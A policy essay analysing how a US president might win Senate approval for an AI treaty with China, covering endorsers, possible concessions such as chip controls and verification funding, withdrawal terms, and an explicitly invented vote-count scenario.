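Obama won 13 Republican votes for New START in 2010, but Republicans have since become less willing to support a Democratic president's agreements. An AI treaty would also be new and much more costly to American companies than New START, and hawkish senators would suspect that a dovish president might sign a bad one. Eleven Republican votes look unlikely without a crisis or a strong endorser.

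A congressional-executive agreement would be easier to approve than a treaty if the House supported it, because it would need the votes of only four Republican senators. Murkowski could plausibly be one of them. She voted for New START, declined to sign Tom Cotton's letter to Iran in 2015 and endorsed a Democrat for governor of Alaska in October 2026. But she also endorsed the Republican who lost to Peltola, and her own seat is up for election in 2028.

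Senators who believe that major arms agreements must be treaties would object to using this form, and some might vote against an agreement for that reason even if they liked its terms. A Democratic president could reduce this problem by asking Congress to authorise negotiations in advance.

### Who could act as an endorser

Van Hollen and Murkowski would help with votes, but they could do little to persuade hawks. With 56 Democrats in favour, the pivotal senator is a Republican, roughly the 11th most favourable of the 44, and the endorser should be more hawkish than that. Several kinds of senator might fit, although none of those named here has supported an AI treaty with China:

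- **A China hawk on the Armed Services or Intelligence Committee.** Cotton would be among the most convincing and the hardest to win. In 2025 he sponsored a bill to require a way of checking the location of exported AI chips. He wanted to stop smuggling to China, but a treaty would need similar technology to find hidden data centres, so he would be well placed to judge whether it worked.
- **A Republican critic of the AI companies.** Hawley could tell colleagues that the danger is real and that the treaty is not a favour to the industry. He would be less useful on whether China would comply, unless intelligence officials supported him.
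- **The Republican leader.** The leader's support would make a yes vote safer for other Republicans, as Everett Dirksen's did in 1963.

A president would probably need more than one endorser, because Republicans have separate doubts about how dangerous AI is, what motivates the AI companies, and whether China is honest. Former military and intelligence officials could help with the doubts about China. But their support for New START did not persuade most Republicans in 2010, so a president should also want an endorser inside the Senate who can negotiate for others, as Bob Corker did.

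The endorser would also have to get involved early. Jon Kyl had collected enough promises to vote against the test ban to defeat it before its supporters knew he was counting votes. No AI treaty exists yet. A president who consulted hawkish Republicans before signing one could learn which terms they would accept while there was still time to negotiate those terms with China.

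## What senators might demand in return for an AI treaty

No senator has said what they would want in return for supporting an AI treaty, because no president has proposed one. Earlier treaties and the AI laws that senators and companies already want suggest seven likely demands, though a real negotiation would probably produce others.

| Possible demand | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Money for military AI and cyber defence | Higher military spending for SALT II, nuclear weapons work for New START |
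| Tighter export controls on chips | The 1997 condition protecting the Australia Group's export controls |
| Public computing and energy projects | The uranium building in Tennessee, 2010 |
| Federal law overriding state AI rules | The reorganisation of foreign policy agencies that Jesse Helms wanted in 1997 |
| Money for verification and intelligence | The 1963 promise to get better at detecting violations |
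| Readiness to resume development | The 1963 promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests |
| Easy exit | Clinton's 1997 letter to Trent Lott about withdrawal |

Kreps and colleagues expect senators who support arms control to receive mostly military concessions in return. If a senator endorsed a treaty in return for something unrelated to defence, other senators would suspect the motive and have less reason to believe that the treaty was safe. By that reasoning, an endorsement of an AI treaty given in return for cyber defence funding would be more convincing than one given for a data centre in the senator's home state. Helms did get a concession unrelated to weapons, but in return he agreed only to allow a vote, not to endorse the treaty.

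### Why AI leaves less to offer

Kennedy could offer senators underground tests and Obama could offer them new weapons facilities because their treaties restricted neither. MIRI's draft treaty is much broader and covers AI training, research and chips, so most spending that would make American AI more powerful would either break its limits or prepare the country to break them.

Chips are the clearest example of a side-payment that could weaken an AI treaty. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take 16 weeks to reach 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's ceiling. If a president won votes by paying for another 100,000, a government that left the treaty could reach 10^27 FLOP in eight weeks. If the president also paid for research that cut the computation needed to a third, the same training would take less than three weeks.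 In 2015 American negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having the material for a bomb, and these side-payments would shorten the equivalent time for AI.

The nuclear bargains had some of this problem too, since the facilities Obama promised could help build more warheads. But that would have taken years, and inspectors could check how many warheads each country had deployed.

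A president could test a concession to senators by imagining that China's leader had made the same one at home. If Xi Jinping won his generals' support by promising them new data centres, few American senators would still think the treaty was safe.

China might also refuse the kind of compensation that Moscow tolerated. The Soviet Union and Russia could respond to American military spending with their own, but China cannot freely buy the best American chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected export controls to widen the American lead in AI. If China stopped training larger models while the United States kept adding chips, China would be further behind when the treaty ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, so hawks would probably want compensation in the areas where China would resist it.

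A looser agreement would leave a president more to offer in return for votes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing AI progress enough for companies to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to check them, without halting training. Under an agreement like that, a president could still offer companies new data centres. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, an agreement loose enough to allow plenty of these offers might be too loose to reduce the risk that far.

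### Military AI and cyber defence

The Pentagon already wants to adopt AI faster, and members of the Armed Services Committee could ask for money to help it do so. MIRI's draft would stop the armed forces from training models above the ceiling, but they could keep using existing models and adapt them with a limited amount of further training. Spending on these uses would not by itself bring superintelligence closer.

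Funding for cyber defence is probably the easiest military concession to make. The government could pay people to use existing models to find and fix weaknesses in power grids, hospitals and military networks. Hawks in both parties could support that, and the work would still be useful if China cheated. Funding for cyber attacks would be riskier, because China might fear that American agencies would use the new tools against the equipment that monitors the treaty.

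A president could also offer senators more spending on weapons that an AI treaty would not limit, such as submarines and missiles. A senator who worries about China may want those as much as better AI. The weapons could cost many billions of dollars, as they did in 1979 and 2010, and some Democrats would object. China would dislike the build-up but could respond with its own, which would leave the limits on AI intact but speed up the arms race in other weapons.

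### Tighter chip controls

Export controls have support in both parties, including from Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, and they cost the government little. Chipmakers would lose sales.

The AI company Anthropic also wants export controls. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

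*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a US decision to loosen export controls on chips just below the most advanced. To get a licence, an exporter had to certify, among other things, that its total shipments to China would not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. In return for supporting a treaty, senators could ask for a lower limit, or for a law to stop a later president from raising it.

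If China had fewer chips, it would need longer to build a banned model. But it might refuse to sign a treaty while the United States was tightening its chip controls, and might even demand that the United States relax them.

Tracking the location of chips would be a safer offer than cutting sales further. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, has recommended that advanced chips carry technology to verify their location, to keep them from reaching the wrong buyers. Inspectors could use the same technology to check that a country had declared all its large clusters. They may need it, given Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes suggested vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

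### Computing and energy projects

Senators like federal projects in their own states, so some might ask for data centres there in return for supporting an AI treaty. Donald Trump backed more data centres in September, alongside a voluntary safety pact with AI companies, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States. It also wants the government to prepare for cooperation with China.

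A new data centre full of AI chips is the most dangerous item on the list, because it directly shortens the time needed to train a banned model. Its owner could promise to use it only for running existing models, but later use many of the same chips for training. Power plants and transmission lines are safer, since homes and factories can use the electricity too. Computers for universities and government laboratories fall in between, and would be acceptable if they were small or if treaty monitors were present from the day they began operating.

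These projects could also run years late, like the uranium building in Tennessee, so a senator might want the money up front.

### Federal law in place of state AI rules

Many AI companies and Republicans want preemption, a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It would cost the government almost nothing, but it divides both parties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the Trump administration failed to get preemption into two bills in 2025. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, also opposed an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* also reports a backlash from Republican governors.

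In 2026 several lawmakers tried to combine preemption of state AI laws with new federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

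Anthropic's position shows what a company that favours regulation might ask for. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists its main terms:

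- It would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.
- The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk.
- The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
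- No other federal agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill sets no standards for the evaluators who would check companies' models, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but the bill does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic then said that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

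Federal preemption of state AI laws would not by itself undo a treaty. States could not permit a training run that federal law prohibited, and stricter state rules would not harm the treaty. The federal rules that might accompany preemption are the greater danger. A treaty like MIRI's would ban training runs based on their size, whereas Anthropic's bill would require the government to prove that a particular model was dangerous. If Congress passed such a bill first, it would have to amend that law to carry out the treaty. A president who offered preemption would do better to include it in the law that applied the treaty to companies.

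### Verification and intelligence

Senators who doubt that China would comply could ask for more inspectors, satellites and intelligence officers. The 17 Democrats who wrote to Trump in September also wanted technology to verify an agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. It notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

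Senators might demand more money for finding AI chips, which, unlike most side-payments, would make the treaty safer. Scher and colleagues want governments to find chips by following supply chains, measuring power use, protecting whistleblowers and sharing intelligence. They give a threshold for the size of cluster to find, but senators would also want to know how often the search would miss one. Extra money could help the search miss fewer clusters, and so persuade a senator who was undecided about the treaty itself.

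Promising to fund verification would be a small concession for a president, because any serious supporter of the treaty would want to fund it anyway. Nixon made a similar concession when he promised to build Trident submarines. China might complain that the money would pay for spying, but MIRI's draft already assumes that both countries will gather their own intelligence.

### Readiness to resume development

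Senators would want to know how quickly the United States could catch up if China broke the treaty. In 1963 the government promised to be ready to resume some atmospheric tests within about two months. The equivalent for AI would be to keep chips in working order, retain skilled engineers and update plans for a large training run. Idle chips lose value quickly and good engineers are expensive, so the government would probably have to pay companies to do this.

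Lifland wants a similar fallback in case negotiations fail. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

A high level of readiness would weaken the treaty by giving each country less warning if the other left, and so more reason to leave first in a crisis. The comparison with 1963 is also limited, because one atmospheric test would not have decided the nuclear competition, while MIRI fears that a single training run could produce an AI that nobody can control.

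The government could retain engineers more safely by paying them to work on AI safety, much as Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts research on controlling and understanding AI systems as part of preparing to resume development. Some of that research would also help people build more capable models, so inspectors would have to decide which projects to allow.

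### A short term and an easy exit

One objection to the test ban treaty in 1999 was that it was permanent. Senators could therefore ask for an AI treaty that expires or is easy to leave. Those terms would cost no money, but they would give China less reason to rely on the treaty.

Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. None of the earlier agreements Finke surveyed had such conditions. They mostly set out how a country could leave before the agreement's goals were met.

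A country could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke's scenario is that a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to rival its members and starts building a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre is about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time it was ready. If no outside country could develop advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

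| Agreement | Notice required to withdraw |
|---|---|
| New START | 3 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| START, 1991 | 6 months |
| MIRI's draft for AI | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. A four-month notice period is fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

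A short notice period would reassure senators who fear being trapped, but would give China little time to respond if the United States left. It would be most dangerous if the United States were also ready to start training quickly. An American government with 100,000 idle H100s could give notice, wait four months and finish a 10^27 FLOP training run four months after that. China would have eight months' warning, compared with 16 under MIRI's draft.

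Finke acknowledges another weakness of the five-year term. If companies expected the treaty to lapse, they could spend its last year preparing for a burst of development. If the text allowed the two-year extension, a president could probably use it without a new Senate vote, as Biden did when he extended New START. After seven years, a further treaty would need another two-thirds majority in the Senate, although Scher and colleagues think the limits might have to last for decades.

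### More interests to satisfy

Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not carry over to issues that affect many industries. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, and most of those that do are ideological. On an issue like trade, where some companies gain and others lose, more groups lobby Congress. The president then has to offer concessions to more people and groups. Senators also learn more from lobbyists, so the president has less of an information advantage.

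An AI treaty would be more like trade in this respect, because AI developers, chipmakers, power companies and state governments would all have something at stake. Some of their demands conflict. Chipmakers want to sell more to China, which hawks want to reduce. AI companies want Congress to override state laws that many state officials want to keep. A president who satisfied one group could therefore create another opponent to win over.

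An industry can also help a treaty pass, as chemical companies did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but those companies expected to lose sales if the Senate rejected it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so even an AI company that wants to slow down might oppose a treaty as strict as the one MIRI proposes.

### A package worked through

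Suppose a president has negotiated a treaty with China like the one MIRI has proposed. In the new Senate, 52 Democrats and three Republicans support it as it stands, and all 100 senators will vote. The numbers below are invented to show how concessions could interact. Each row adds one item to those above it.

| Package | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alone | 52 | 3 | 55 |
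| Money for verification and intelligence | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| Submarines, missiles and cyber defence | 52 | 9 | 61 |
| Existing chip controls written into law, with location checks | 53 | 12 | 65 |
| Five-year term, six months' notice to withdraw | 52 | 15 | 67 |
| Federal law overriding state AI rules | 46 | 18 | 64 |

The money for verification wins over a Democrat from a conservative state and two Republicans who had doubted that inspectors could catch China cheating. The weapons and cyber defence win over four Republicans who care most about the military balance, but lose the vote of one Democrat who, like George McGovern in 1979, thinks a build-up defeats the purpose of the treaty.

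The chip controls win over three Republicans who share Cotton's interest in tracking chips and a Democrat who shares Schumer's concern about Chinese access to them. The five-year term wins over three more Republicans, who would not accept a permanent treaty, but loses a Democrat who, like Bernie Sanders, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The treaty now has exactly the 67 votes it needs.

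Adding federal preemption of state AI laws then attracts three Republicans who, like Ted Cruz, favour lighter regulation, but drives away six Democrats who want to protect their states' laws, so the president should leave it out. The package also omits new data centres and readiness for large training runs. Either might win a few more Republicans, but could lose China's support for the treaty.

Beijing could still refuse to sign unless the president dropped the chip controls. Dropping them would lose the four senators they had won over, leaving the treaty with 63 votes. That is too few to approve a treaty but enough to end Senate debate on a congressional-executive agreement, which could pass instead if the House also approved it and none of the 63 insisted on a treaty.
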